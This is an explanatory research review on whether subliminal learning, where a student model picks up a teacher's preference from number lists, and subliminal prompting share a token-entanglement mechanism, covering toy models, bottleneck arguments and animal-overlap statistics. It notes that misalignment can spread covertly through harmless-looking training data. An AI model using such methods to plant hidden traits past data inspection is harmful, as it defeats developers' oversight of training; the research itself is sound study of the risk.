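# Do subliminal prompting and subliminal learning in language models share a mechanism?

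## What are subliminal learning and subliminal prompting?

Subliminal learning and subliminal prompting both change a language model's stated preferences using text with no apparent connection to those preferences. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with an instruction to love owls, for example, writes lists of numbers. A student model trains on these lists and then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than it did before. In subliminal prompting, which involves no training, a user tells a model that it loves a certain number, then asks for its favourite animal, and the answer shifts towards one particular animal.

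Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper the following year. The effect matters for AI safety because developers increasingly use models to write training data for other models, and a trait could spread through data that looks harmless on inspection. Subliminal prompting came out of an attempt to explain the effect. Zur, Loftus and colleagues asked in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) whether the right number in a prompt could give a model a trait without fine-tuning.

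### Some background on language models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a short string of digits. Vocabularies differ in how they treat numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 has a token for each of the 1,110 strings of one to three digits, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models split multi-digit numbers into several tokens. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) examines this difference.

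To continue a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable. No token gets a probability of exactly zero, so when a model is about to answer "owl", every number in its vocabulary still has a tiny probability. Normally the software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

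A system prompt is text placed before the user's message that gives the model standing instructions, such as to answer in Spanish. It affects the model only while it is there. Fine-tuning has a lasting effect because it trains a finished model on further examples and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes fine-tuning as maximising the sum of log Pr[*r* | *p*] over all the examples, where *p* is a prompt and *r* is the response to it. If the responses come from another model, so that one model learns to imitate the other, this is called distillation, a common way to build smaller or cheaper models.

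Most of the fine-tuning experiments on subliminal learning use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) write the new weight matrix as *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*. Here *W*₀ is the original matrix, *A* and *B* are thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and *r* is the rank, which limits how complex the change can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-8 addition has 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the matrix itself.

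### Subliminal learning, step by step

Most later papers closely follow the original procedure. The usual model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights, which anyone can download. Cloud's group found its most consistent effects in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the group's main experiments used.

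The teacher is the ordinary model with a system prompt. For cats, the prompt begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time", then names cats as the model's favourite animal and ends with an instruction to imbue its answers with that love. The teacher doesn't have to be fine-tuned, but Cloud's group found that fine-tuned teachers can pass on a preference too.

The experimenters then ask this teacher for numbers. They typically give it a few, such as 378, 232, 489 and 550, and ask for more in the same format. Templates vary the wording and can produce about 640,000 different requests, by Nief and colleagues' count. The replies look dull. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Gemma 2B, a small Google model, was given an owl prompt and the numbers 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483. It returned the same five numbers twice over, in shuffled order.

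A filter throws out every reply that breaks the format, including any with words in it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, had each teacher write 30,000 replies, then filtered them and cut them down to 10,000 so that every student had the same amount of data. Numbers that pass a format filter can still allude to an animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to rule this out by having another language model check each list for anything feline, such as a 9, for a cat's nine lives, or the run 99, 97, 116, which spells "cat" in the standard computer code for letters. Students still picked up the preference.

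Researchers then fine-tune the student on requests for numbers, paired with the lists that the teacher wrote in reply. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher but never sees the teacher's system prompt. Van der Weijden's group trained on the 10,000 pairs three times using LoRA at rank 8, the same rank that Cloud's group used for its open-weight models. Each experiment takes little computing. Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, averaging just under an hour each on a single graphics processor, including data generation and evaluation.

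Last, the experimenters ask the student 50 differently worded questions about animals, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word," and collect 100 answers to each. None of the questions mentions the trait. The score is the share of these 5,000 answers that contain the target animal's name, and the trait has transferred if that share is higher than it was before training. Fine-tuning on any numbers might change a model's answers about animals, so van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a control student on numbers from a model with no animal in its prompt.

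In Nief and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and rank-8 LoRA, training on nothing but numbers raised the share of cat answers from 9.5% to 39.0% and the share of owl answers from 1.3% to 10.9%. These are large changes, though the owl student still named some other animal about nine times in ten. The wording of an answer can change too, as in "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Matching names is a crude measure, since students of wolf-loving teachers often chose "wolverine", which isn't counted.

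Number lists are the simplest carrier, but the original work also reported transfer through computer code and through chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The traits transferred included misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, as well as favourite animals. Transfer happened mainly between models with the same starting weights, which is probably the best early clue to the mechanism. It suggests that the numbers don't carry a hidden meaning about owls that any model could pick up, since a student from a different family ought then to pick it up too. Blank and colleagues infer that the teacher's outputs hold traces specific to one model, from which a student with the same weights can recover the preference.

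Cloud's group also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights, on average, towards the teacher's. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) summarises this theorem. It fits the number-list experiment only loosely, because a teacher that differs from the student only by a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so the student's weights have nothing to move towards.

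### Subliminal prompting, step by step

Subliminal prompting starts with a search for a number. Zur and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt telling it to love owls and asked for its favourite animal. The most probable next token was "owl". They then looked further down the ranking for the most probable numbers, one of which was "087". The model would hardly ever answer "087", but its logits still ranked some numbers above others.

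They then removed the owl prompt. In a fresh conversation, they used the system prompt to tell the model to love the number 087, and again asked about its favourite animal. "Owl", which had a probability of 1% without the number, rose into the five most likely tokens. The effect was much larger for "cat", whose probability rose from 1% to 90% with "You love the number 23" in the system prompt. The size of the effect varies enormously between pairs of animal and number, and for some animals there is hardly any effect.

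The weights stay exactly as they were throughout. Remove the sentence about the number and the effect goes with it.

Velmurugan's version of the test measures this without collecting thousands of answers. Velmurugan tells the model that it loves the number, thinks about it all the time, and has it as its favourite number, in almost the same words as the animal prompt. After the user's question, Velmurugan adds the beginning of a reply, "My favorite animal is the", so that the natural next token is the name of an animal, and reads that token's probability directly from the softmax. If a name such as "sea turtle" takes more than one token, Velmurugan scores the first. Chauhan and Shah divide the animal's probability with "you love" and the number in the prompt by its probability without them, so a ratio above 1 is an increase. Even a large increase may be too small for a user to notice. If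 the probability rises from 0.001% to 0.01%, the ratio is 10, but the animal will still almost never appear in an answer.

### The two methods side by side

| | Subliminal learning | Subliminal prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier of the signal | About 10,000 number lists from the teacher | One number in the system prompt |
| Model weights | Change during fine-tuning | Stay fixed |
| Context at the test | A neutral question about animals | The same kind of question, plus the number |
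| Usual measure | Share of sampled answers that name the animal | Probability of the animal's name as the next token |
| Comparison | The share before training, or a control student | The probability without the number |

The two measures are closely related, but their figures aren't directly comparable. A next-token probability is exact, but only for one wording of the question, not the other 49. Before any number was added to the prompt or any training was done, Zur and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's preference for cats at 1%, while Nief and colleagues measured it at 9.5%. The gap presumably comes from the questions and the default system prompt, since the model is the same. Prompting then raised "cat" to 90% and fine-tuning raised it to 39%, but given this gap, the difference is weak evidence that prompting is the stronger method.

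The two also differ in how the numbers are chosen. In subliminal prompting, the experimenter searches for a promising number and uses only that one. In subliminal learning, the student trains on whatever numbers the teacher writes, without anyone selecting them, so 087 can influence the student only if it appears often enough in the lists. The search also uses the question about animals, where a number makes no sense as an answer, whereas the teacher writes its lists in a setting that calls for only numbers. A number that stands out in the first setting may not stand out in the second, which matters for whether the two effects share a mechanism.

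Zur and colleagues reported that the two methods work on many of the same animals and fail on many of the same ones. They proposed token entanglement as a common cause. This is the hypothesis that raising the probability of one token also raises that of a seemingly unrelated one, and vice versa. If they are right, the 23 in a prompt and the numbers in a training set act through the same kind of link between a number and an animal. But the overlap in results could be a coincidence of a small sample, and even if it is real, the two methods could produce similar results for different reasons.

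## How could token entanglement produce both effects?

Zur and colleagues explain subliminal learning in three steps. A system prompt about loving owls makes the teacher more likely to produce the concept token "owl" in whatever it writes next, including lists of numbers. Because "owl" and "087" are entangled, "087" also becomes more likely and appears in the lists more often. The student learns from the lists to give "087" a higher probability, which also raises the probability of "owl" because the entanglement works in both directions.

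On this account, if the training only makes 087 more probable, then subliminal prompting, which tells the model that it loves 087, might have the same result without any training. Zur and colleagues took the success of prompting as support for their hypothesis.

The first step requires a model that loves owls to give "owl" a higher logit even halfway through a list of numbers, which Zur and colleagues don't report measuring. The model obviously does this when someone asks about its favourite animal, but it's much less obvious that it does so in a list of numbers, where "owl" would be a bizarre thing to write.

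### Overlapping vectors

A model's last operation before the softmax is a matrix multiplication. By then its layers have turned the text so far into a hidden state *h*, a vector of *d* numbers. The unembedding matrix *U* has one row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits are

z = Uh

The logit of "owl" is therefore the dot product of owl's row, u_owl, with *h* (multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results). Now suppose that the owl prompt pushes the hidden state by an amount α in the direction of owl's row, so that *h* becomes *h* + α u_owl. The logit of 087 then changes by

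Δz_087 = α (u_087 · u_owl)

If the two rows have a positive dot product, 087 rises along with "owl". The dot product is the same in either order, so the link should also work in reverse, with a push along 087's row raising "owl".

A toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers shows the sizes involved. The push is 2 along u_owl.

| Token | Row of *U* | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
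| owl | (1, 0) | +2.0 |
| 087 | (0.3, 0.95) | +0.6 |
| 412 | (−0.2, 0.98) | −0.4 |

The gap between the logits of 087 and 412 grows by 1, which multiplies the odds of 087 over 412 by *e*, or about 2.7, whatever the initial value of *h*. A teacher that used to write the two numbers equally often now writes 087 about 73% of the time when it writes one of them.

The student starts with the two numbers equally likely and the probability of "owl" negligible. When it trains on an example of 087, the gradient of log p(087) with respect to *h* is u_087 minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. That average is (0.05, 0.965), so the gradient is (0.25, −0.015). A small step in this direction changes owl's logit the most, raising it by 0.25 times the step size, even though the student never trains on that token. The step raises 087's own logit by only 0.06 times its size, because most of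 087's row is common to both numbers and cancels out.

An example of 412 produces exactly the opposite gradient. If the lists contained the two numbers equally often, the gradients would cancel on average and the student would learn nothing about owls. It learns only because 087 appears more often than it already predicts. Training continues to shift the student until its odds match the teacher's 73:27 split. By then its owl logit has risen by 1.99, close to the teacher's original push of 2.

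The toy model's simplifications favor the hypothesis, though. With three tokens in two dimensions, the two number logits completely determine the owl logit (it always equals 2.02 z_087 − 1.96 z_412), which isn't true of a real model. The toy model also has only one hidden state, whereas a real student adjusts its weights while writing numbers, and the adjustment has to carry over to a question about animals. And a higher logit for "owl" helps only if the logits for other animals don't rise equally. If the row for "cat" overlaps with 087 just as much, the student's odds of choosing an owl over a cat don't change.

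### The softmax bottleneck

Zur and colleagues attribute the overlap between the "owl" token and a number token to the softmax bottleneck, which arises because a modern model has far more tokens than hidden dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 128,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Each token has a row in the unembedding matrix, and at most 4,096 rows can all be at right angles to one another, so some of the 128,000 have to overlap.

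The idea goes back to *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), which proves that a small enough hidden state makes some errors unavoidable. Let **A** be a table of the true log-probabilities of every next token in every context. If the size of the hidden state, *d*, is smaller than rank(**A**) − 1, the model's distribution is wrong in at least one context, whatever its weights. The narrow output layer also affects training because it compresses a gradient with one entry per token into one with only *d* entries, as *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) notes. A correction meant only for the student's probability of 087 therefore generally changes the hidden state in a way that also changes the probabilities of other tokens.

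The bottleneck is a weaker constraint than it looks. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a model with only two hidden dimensions can give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary. Any softmax leaves small probabilities for unrelated tokens, even with as many hidden dimensions as tokens, so these probabilities are not evidence of a bottleneck, although Zur and colleagues imply that they are.

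A commenter on their post made a more damaging objection. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. Their cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1, is typically about 1/√*d* in size, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, compared with 0.3 between "owl" and 087 in the toy model. The bottleneck doesn't force much more overlap than this. The Welch bound, a standard result in geometry, implies that among 128,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions at least one pair must have a cosine of about 0.015 or more in absolute value. Even the best match for "owl" among Llama's 1,110 number tokens would reach only about 0.05 by chance. A larger overlap would have to come from how training arranged the rows, as the commenter suggested.

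Small overlaps can still matter if the prompt raises owl's logit enough. Suppose the owl prompt raises it by 10 and all the rows have the same length. The logit of a number with a cosine of 0.05 then rises by 0.5, which makes that number about 1.6 times as likely relative to a number with no overlap. A more typical number becomes around 17% more or less likely. The objection therefore doesn't rule out entanglement by chance, but many weak signals would have to add up somehow.

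### Statistical leakage

Zur and colleagues point to statistical leakage, in which a teacher's probabilities reveal more than its actual answers. They take the idea from *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, in which Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained small teacher networks to memorise randomly assigned labels. Because the labels had no pattern, a student should have no way to work out the ones it hasn't seen. Behrens and Zdeborová gave students only part of the data, but with the teacher's probability for every possible label (soft labels) instead of just the correct label. In an example with three labels, students trained on soft labels for 60% of the points got about 50% of the remaining labels right, compared with about 30% for students that saw only the correct labels. In some other experiments, the soft-label students recovered every held-out label.

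The result depended heavily on temperature, which the logits are divided by before the softmax. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and makes differences between unlikely answers easier to see. In a modular arithmetic test, students copied the teacher's function closely at a temperature of 10. At 0.1, where soft labels are nearly the same as ordinary labels, the students' performance no longer depended on the teacher.

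A student in subliminal learning sees only the numbers that the teacher happened to write, never the probabilities behind them. But frequencies approach probabilities as the sample grows, and Zur and colleagues suggest that some 30,000 sampled numbers are enough to leak the teacher's logits. (The usual training set of 10,000 lists probably contains more numbers than that, since each list has several.)

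Whether 30,000 numbers are enough depends on how the signal is spread. Suppose a teacher chooses among 1,000 equally likely numbers. Each should appear about 30 times, give or take five or six. If entanglement makes 087 2.7 times as likely, it appears about 80 times, far more than chance would explain. If entanglement makes 087 only 10% more likely, the expected count rises from 30 to 33, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. But if 50 different numbers each become 10% more likely, their combined expected count rises from 1,500 to 1,650, an increase about four times the typical chance variation. Leakage can therefore make up for weak links if there are enough of them.

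This partly answers the objection about random vectors, at least for fine-tuning. Llama's 1,110 number rows span up to 1,110 of the 4,096 dimensions. If the rows were random, about 27% of the squared length of owl's row would lie within that span. In an idealised model where the teacher's push was the same in every context, a student that matched all the number logits with the smallest possible change to *h* would recover about 27% of the push on "owl", with very little effect on other animals. A prompt with a single number lacks this advantage. So under this version of the hypothesis, fine-tuning could work through chance overlaps that are much too weak for prompting.

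This version seems to predict subliminal learning in the wrong models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct splits numbers into single digits, like the Qwen3 models that Velmurugan tested. It therefore has only ten digit rows, and the same calculation gives about 0.3%. Yet Qwen2.5 is the standard open model for demonstrating subliminal learning, while Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. The splitting also makes Zur and colleagues' main example hard to interpret, since "087" is three tokens in Qwen2.5 and has no row of its own.

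There is also evidence against the idea that rarely chosen numbers carry the signal. Zur and colleagues write that the kind of leakage Behrens and Zdeborová found would be impossible if the student saw only the teacher's most probable label each time. Nief and colleagues tried teachers that always write their most probable token, and this worked better than random sampling for cats, while higher temperatures worked better for eagles. They guess that the best temperature depends on how confident the teacher is at the digits where its preference makes a difference. A teacher that always picks its top number still reveals some information, because the student sees that choice for thousands of different requests. Since these lists contain no unlikely numbers, at least the preference for cats can be passed on without them.

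### A direct test of the output vectors

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) edits the rows to test whether overlap between them can pass a preference from one model to another, which the evidence above does not show. Madl fine-tuned a teacher to favour a single token, such as "seven" or "owl". A student then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text. The training objective left out the favoured token, so training did not directly reward the student for raising that token's probability. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the probability still rose from about 0.007% to around 50%.

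When Madl edited the token's row of the unembedding matrix to remove its overlap with its nearest neighbours, the effect shrank by a factor of more than 500. Removing the same number of random directions did nothing. Freezing the whole matrix during training left the effect intact, so the student must have acquired the preference by moving its hidden state, as in the toy model. A single direction of movement accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much each token rose.

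This is good evidence that the arithmetic works in real models, but much weaker evidence for a link between owls and numbers. The neighbours that rose with "owl" were "eagle" and other forms of "owl", and those that rose with "seven" were other number words. Madl also tried number lists, but there the trait was a favourite digit, which overlaps with other numbers anyway. The probability of that digit rose from 0.015% to only 1.7%, though removing the overlap again removed the effect. Madl doesn't claim that entanglement is the main carrier of preferences like those for animals. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* traces a different trait, a bias towards particular answer letters in multiple-choice questions. Entanglement geometry predicted which letters transferred most strongly, but again the trait and its carrier may involve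 the same kind of token.

Madl's results are also evidence against the bottleneck as the source of the overlap. If the overlap came from having too few dimensions, the effect should weaken as the hidden state grows relative to the vocabulary. In the Pythia family, the effect generally got stronger with size, up to 6.9 billion parameters. Gemma-3-270M had the smallest hidden state relative to its vocabulary of all the models tested, but it showed the weakest effect. The relevant overlaps seem to come from training, which gives similar rows to words with similar uses.

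That creates a new difficulty for token entanglement. Separately trained models learn much the same similarities between words, and Madl's hidden preference passed just as easily from Pythia into RedPajama-3B, which was trained separately. Subliminal learning through number lists, however, works mainly between models with the same starting weights. If an overlap between "owl" and 087 explains it, that overlap should be specific to one model, which suggests the kind of accidental overlap that geometry keeps small.

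### The number in the prompt is an input

Subliminal prompting raises a further problem, because the hypothesis is about output vectors and the number in a prompt is an input. The model looks up 087 in its embedding matrix, which in most larger models is separate from the output matrix, and the resulting vector passes through every layer (32 in Llama 3.1 8B) before the model names an animal. The output vector u_087 affects the answer only if something in those layers pushes the final hidden state towards it.

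One possible link is that reading about its love of 087 makes a model slightly more inclined to write "087" anywhere, even in an answer about animals. This would push *h* along u_087, and in the toy model a push of 2 raises owl's logit by 0.6. The link is plausible because language models often repeat what is in their context, but it's an assumption about the layers that doesn't follow from the bottleneck.

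The size of the effect is also hard to explain this way. For "cat" to go from 1% to 90% when the prompt mentions 23, its logit has to rise by about 6.8 relative to the alternatives. If the cosine between the two rows were 0.05 and the rows were equally long, the logit of 23 would have to rise by about 136, and the model would answer "23" long before the logit rose that far. Either the overlap is many times larger than chance would produce, or the number raises the probability of "cat" mostly through some other process in the layers.

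Another commenter on the post pointed out that Zur and colleagues hadn't tested the link directly. They had shown that a number in the prompt raises an animal's probability at a later position, but not that the two tokens' probabilities rise together at the same position because their rows overlap. The commenter suggested asking the model to repeat the word "owl" and checking whether 087 becomes more likely than other numbers at that position. Other suggestions were to measure the cosine between the rows, or to remove the direction that separates "owl" from another animal from 087's embedding and see whether the link weakens.

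Zur and colleagues' later workshop paper, "Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning", offers at least a partial reply. According to Velmurugan, it found that the fixed output vectors can identify numbers that work in prompts. That would be surprising if the vectors had nothing to do with the effect, although Velmurugan's own measurements show only a weak relationship. Velmurugan also warns that "entanglement" can mean several things: two tokens' probabilities may rise and fall together, their output vectors may overlap, the animal may be readable from a hidden state, or a hidden state may control the answer. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. The original prompting results are evidence that the probabilities move together, while the bottleneck explains why the output vectors might overlap.

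Chauhan and Shah have the clearest evidence that overlapping output vectors aren't enough. They compared Llama-3.2-1B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The training hardly changed the output vectors (the correlation between the two versions was 0.979), so the overlap was already there beforehand. But prompting with the best number for each animal raised that animal's probability in only 1 of 20 cases before the training, compared with 18 of 20 after it.

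This fits the idea that "you love 087" has to push the hidden state towards 087 before any overlap can matter, since a model that doesn't follow instructions may not act on the sentence. Chauhan and Shah consider that explanation and the possibility that instruction training creates internal machinery specifically for preferences. They propose telling the model only that "the number is 087", without mentioning love. The effect should disappear if it depends on machinery for preferences, but a similar gap between the two versions of the model should remain if it depends on a general ability to follow instructions.

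## Do the two methods succeed and fail on the same animals?

Part of the case for a shared mechanism comes from comparing which animals each method works on. Of the 18 animals Zur and colleagues examined, subliminal prompting worked on 12, while subliminal learning had worked on 7. They name three animals on which both methods worked (bear, cat and penguin) and three on which both failed (bull, dog and lion), and they take this to imply that token entanglement drives both effects. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on the results for the other 12 animals and on what counted as working.

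### What counted as a success

The 12 prompting successes come from the group's own tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For fine-tuning, the group relied on a chart in the original subliminal learning paper instead of training new students. That chart presumably covers the same model, since the number lists the group took from the original work came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Zur and colleagues give no threshold for success with either method and no full list of results. "Cat", which reaches 90% with the right number in the prompt, would count as a success under any reasonable threshold. "Owl", their main example, is less clear, because a token can be among the five most likely answers while the model still usually names another animal. Depending on the threshold, "owl" might not be one of their 12 successes.

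The group's released data don't fill the gap. *Was it owl a dream*, a LessWrong forum post by a machine-learning researcher who reanalysed the data, lists the animals covered: dolphin, octopus, panda, sea turtle, quokka, koala, peacock, snow leopard, sea otter and honeybee. The list doesn't include the owl or any of the six animals named as shared successes or failures. The post also notes that the group's code switches freely between models with one and eight billion parameters, whereas the count of 12 is for a model with seven billion. Velmurugan later also tested 18 animals, but they can't be the same 18 because they don't include the bull.

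The two groups also report the fine-tuning results differently. According to Nief and colleagues, the original work found subliminal learning in open-weight models for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. Zur's group counted seven, including the bear. Most likely, both groups read the same results but applied different thresholds, and the bear's increase met only one of them. If Nief's group is right about the bear, the two methods disagree on one of the three animals named as shared successes.

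### What the count can show

If the two methods had nothing in common, some animals would still appear on both lists. Prompting worked on two-thirds of the 18 animals, so by luck alone about two-thirds of the 7 fine-tuning successes, or 4.7, should also be prompting successes. The probability of exactly *k* shared successes is

P(k) = C(12, k) × C(6, 7 − k) / C(18, 7)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The totals also determine how many animals fail with both methods. Prompting failed on six animals, and fine-tuning must have worked on 7 − *k* of those, which leaves *k* − 1 shared failures.

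| Shared successes | Shared failures | Animals on which the methods agree | Chance of at least this much overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 of 18 | 88% |
| 5 | 4 | 9 of 18 | 57% |
| 6 | 5 | 11 of 18 | 20% |
| 7 | 6 | 13 of 18 | 2.5% |

The table starts at four shared successes because Zur and colleagues name three shared failures, and there can be that many only if the methods share at least four successes. They leave at least one of those successes unnamed. Two unrelated methods would share four or more successes 88% of the time, so the six examples alone are almost no evidence of a common cause.

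The full list could be better evidence. If all 7 fine-tuning successes were among the 12 prompting successes, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 2.5%, which is suggestive. If one of the 7 fell outside, the probability would rise to 20%. A single borderline animal, such as the bear, can make that difference, so the missing threshold matters a lot.

The shorter list from Nief's group would weaken the case further. It has only four fine-tuning successes, so even a perfect overlap would happen by chance about 16% of the time, assuming all four animals were among the 18. With that list, no result on the 18 animals could be strong evidence for a shared mechanism if each animal counts only as a success or a failure.

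Comparing the sizes of the effects would be more informative. If token entanglement drives both, the animals that a number in the prompt boosts most should also transfer most through fine-tuning. This comparison would distinguish an animal that reaches 90% from one that barely passes the threshold, and it wouldn't depend on where the threshold was set.

Even if the two methods' successes overlap as much as possible, prompting worked on at least five animals for which fine-tuning failed. Given this gap, Zur and colleagues suggest that adding more of the entangled numbers to the training data might strengthen subliminal learning. That would make sense if the link between number and animal exists but the teacher rarely writes the right number. The gap could also have a simpler explanation. Only prompting uses a hand-picked number, so it should succeed more often whether or not the two methods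 share a mechanism.

### Other reasons for an overlap

The chance calculation treats all animals as equally easy to promote, but they surely aren't. A model names some animals readily and others rarely, which could produce an overlap even if particular numbers had no link to particular animals.

For example, in the rank-8 fine-tuning results from Nief and colleagues, training multiplied the odds by about 9 for owls and 6 for cats. But if success meant reaching 20%, the cat would pass at 39.0% and the owl would fail at 10.9%, only because the cat started higher.

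The same thing would happen with prompting. Suppose a number in the prompt multiplies an animal's odds by 20. An animal that starts at 5% ends up at 51%, while one that starts at 0.1% reaches only 2%. Both methods would then tend to succeed with animals the model already names often and fail with those it rarely names. Their successes and failures would overlap even if prompting worked through a process unrelated to fine-tuning.

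Prior popularity can't explain all of the differences, though, and some animals seem to be harder to promote for other reasons. In the same group's experiments, the wolf started at 8.9%, close to the cat, but reached only 20.8% at rank 8, a 2.7-fold increase in its odds. Popularity among people doesn't predict success either, since dogs and lions are both among the named failures.

*Was it owl a dream* describes another large difference between animals. The data that Zur's group released show how much each number's logit changes, just before the model names its favourite, when the system prompt tells it to love a certain animal. The logits of all the numbers rose by about 9 with the peacock prompt, whereas every number's logit fell by at least 0.06 with the octopus prompt. The changes varied much more between animals than between numbers for the same animal.

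A rise in logits that all numbers share can't pass a preference on through number lists. If every number's logit goes up by 9, the odds of one number against another don't change, and a teacher that writes only numbers will write the same lists as before. Only the smaller differences between numbers could carry a signal. But the finding does show that a measure of "entanglement" can mostly reflect something about the animal. To show that the two effects share more than that, one would need to find that the numbers that bring out cats in a prompt also carry the preference for cats in the training data.

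### A failure may come from the training

Both methods fail on some of the same animals. Zur and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may fail when no token is strongly entangled with the animal. If this explained the failure for dogs, we would expect a dog-loving teacher's lists to contain few traces of its preference.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested whether such traces exist without relying on a student to learn them. Their starting point is that a teacher with a system prompt writes lists that are more probable under that prompt than under any other. More precisely, they define the loss of a system prompt *s* as

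L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s)]

where *x* is a request for numbers, *y* is the teacher's reply and *p* is the probability that the original model gives to that reply. With unlimited, unfiltered data, the teacher's own prompt has the lowest possible loss. So in principle one can recover the prompt from the numbers by searching for the text that best predicts them.

An exhaustive search is infeasible, so the group replaced the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and trained those to predict the number lists, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It then asked the model to repeat its system prompt in words and built up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predicted the lists. From one set of cat lists, the method produced a prompt about an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

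Hu and colleagues applied this to lists from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs, so at least three of the five dog runs succeeded. The numbers therefore contain information about the teacher's love of dogs, even though dogs are on Zur's list of shared failures.

The same happened with students based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their favourite animals changed very little after training on number lists, but the method still recovered prompts that named the teacher's animal. Hu and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning often fails because the usual training can't pick up or express what is in the data, and changing the training set-up did produce transfer in these models.

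This doesn't rule out token entanglement, since the information in the lists could take many forms, including a slight excess of certain numbers. But it does mean that a failure in fine-tuning is poor evidence that the link between number and animal is missing. If prompting fails for dogs because no number makes the model more likely to name them, and fine-tuning fails for dogs because of how the student trains, the two methods fail on the same animal by coincidence.

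### Can tests on an untrained student predict transfer?

Instead of relying on the crude count, we can measure something in the model before any fine-tuning and check whether it predicts how well each animal transfers. If subliminal prompting and subliminal learning share a mechanism, measures of the prompting effect should predict transfer well.

Blank and colleagues found the best predictor so far of which animals transfer through fine-tuning, and it doesn't involve numbers. They took the average change that an animal prompt makes to the residual stream, added it to the model without the prompt, and counted how often the model named the animal. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between these counts and the fine-tuning results was 0.752, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Adding the change never made the model name raccoons, rabbits,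 giraffes or frogs, and none of the four transferred through fine-tuning.

The peacock at first looked like an exception. It responded strongly to the added change but didn't transfer after two passes through the training data. After ten passes it did, at a similar rate. If the experiment had ended at two, the peacock would have counted as a fine-tuning failure. This is another sign that a simple list of successes depends heavily on when and how one measures them.

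Before seeing the outcomes for 16 animals, Velmurugan then tried to predict them using three measures from models with fixed weights. None passed the statistical cut-off. For comparison, Velmurugan also checked the steering results that Blank's group released.

| What the measure captures | Rank correlation with transfer |
|---|---|
| Output-vector similarity: how well the cosine between the output vectors of an animal and a number predicts that number's effect in a prompt | 0.562 |
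| Causal donor control: how far the animal's score follows a hidden state copied from a run with a different number | 0.111 |
| Steering: how often the model names the animal after the added change to its residual stream | 0.768 |

Output-vector similarity is the measure closest to Zur's original hypothesis, and its result was inconclusive. After correction for testing several measures, its *q*-value, which estimates the share of false alarms among results at least this strong, was 0.078, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff. Without the correction, a correlation this large would arise by chance roughly 2.5% of the time.

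Sixteen animals are also too few to rank the measures with much confidence. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.562 on 16 cases is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.8, and a correlation of 0.768 with values from about 0.4 to 0.9. Steering is probably the better predictor, but output-vector similarity could be nearly as good.

Noisy outcomes make this harder still, since each animal had only one training run. Nief and colleagues found that the effect varies a lot with the random seed used to generate the teacher's lists, much more than with the training seed, so an animal's rank could depend partly on which lists its teacher happened to generate. Such noise usually pulls correlations towards zero, so the true relationships may be stronger than the measured ones. Velmurugan's main measurements also come from Llama 3.1 models, in which Nief's group found no subliminal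 learning from number lists.

The low figure for causal donor control is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it looks. It measures how early in the model's layers the number's influence on the answer becomes established. It doesn't directly measure how strongly a number favours an animal, and there's no obvious reason why an animal whose score settles early should transfer well.

If steering really is the best predictor, then much of the variation in fine-tuning comes from how easily the model shifts towards each animal, regardless of the cause. The same ease should help prompts with numbers. We should therefore expect some overlap between the two lists even if the numbers act through entirely different mechanisms in prompting and fine-tuning.

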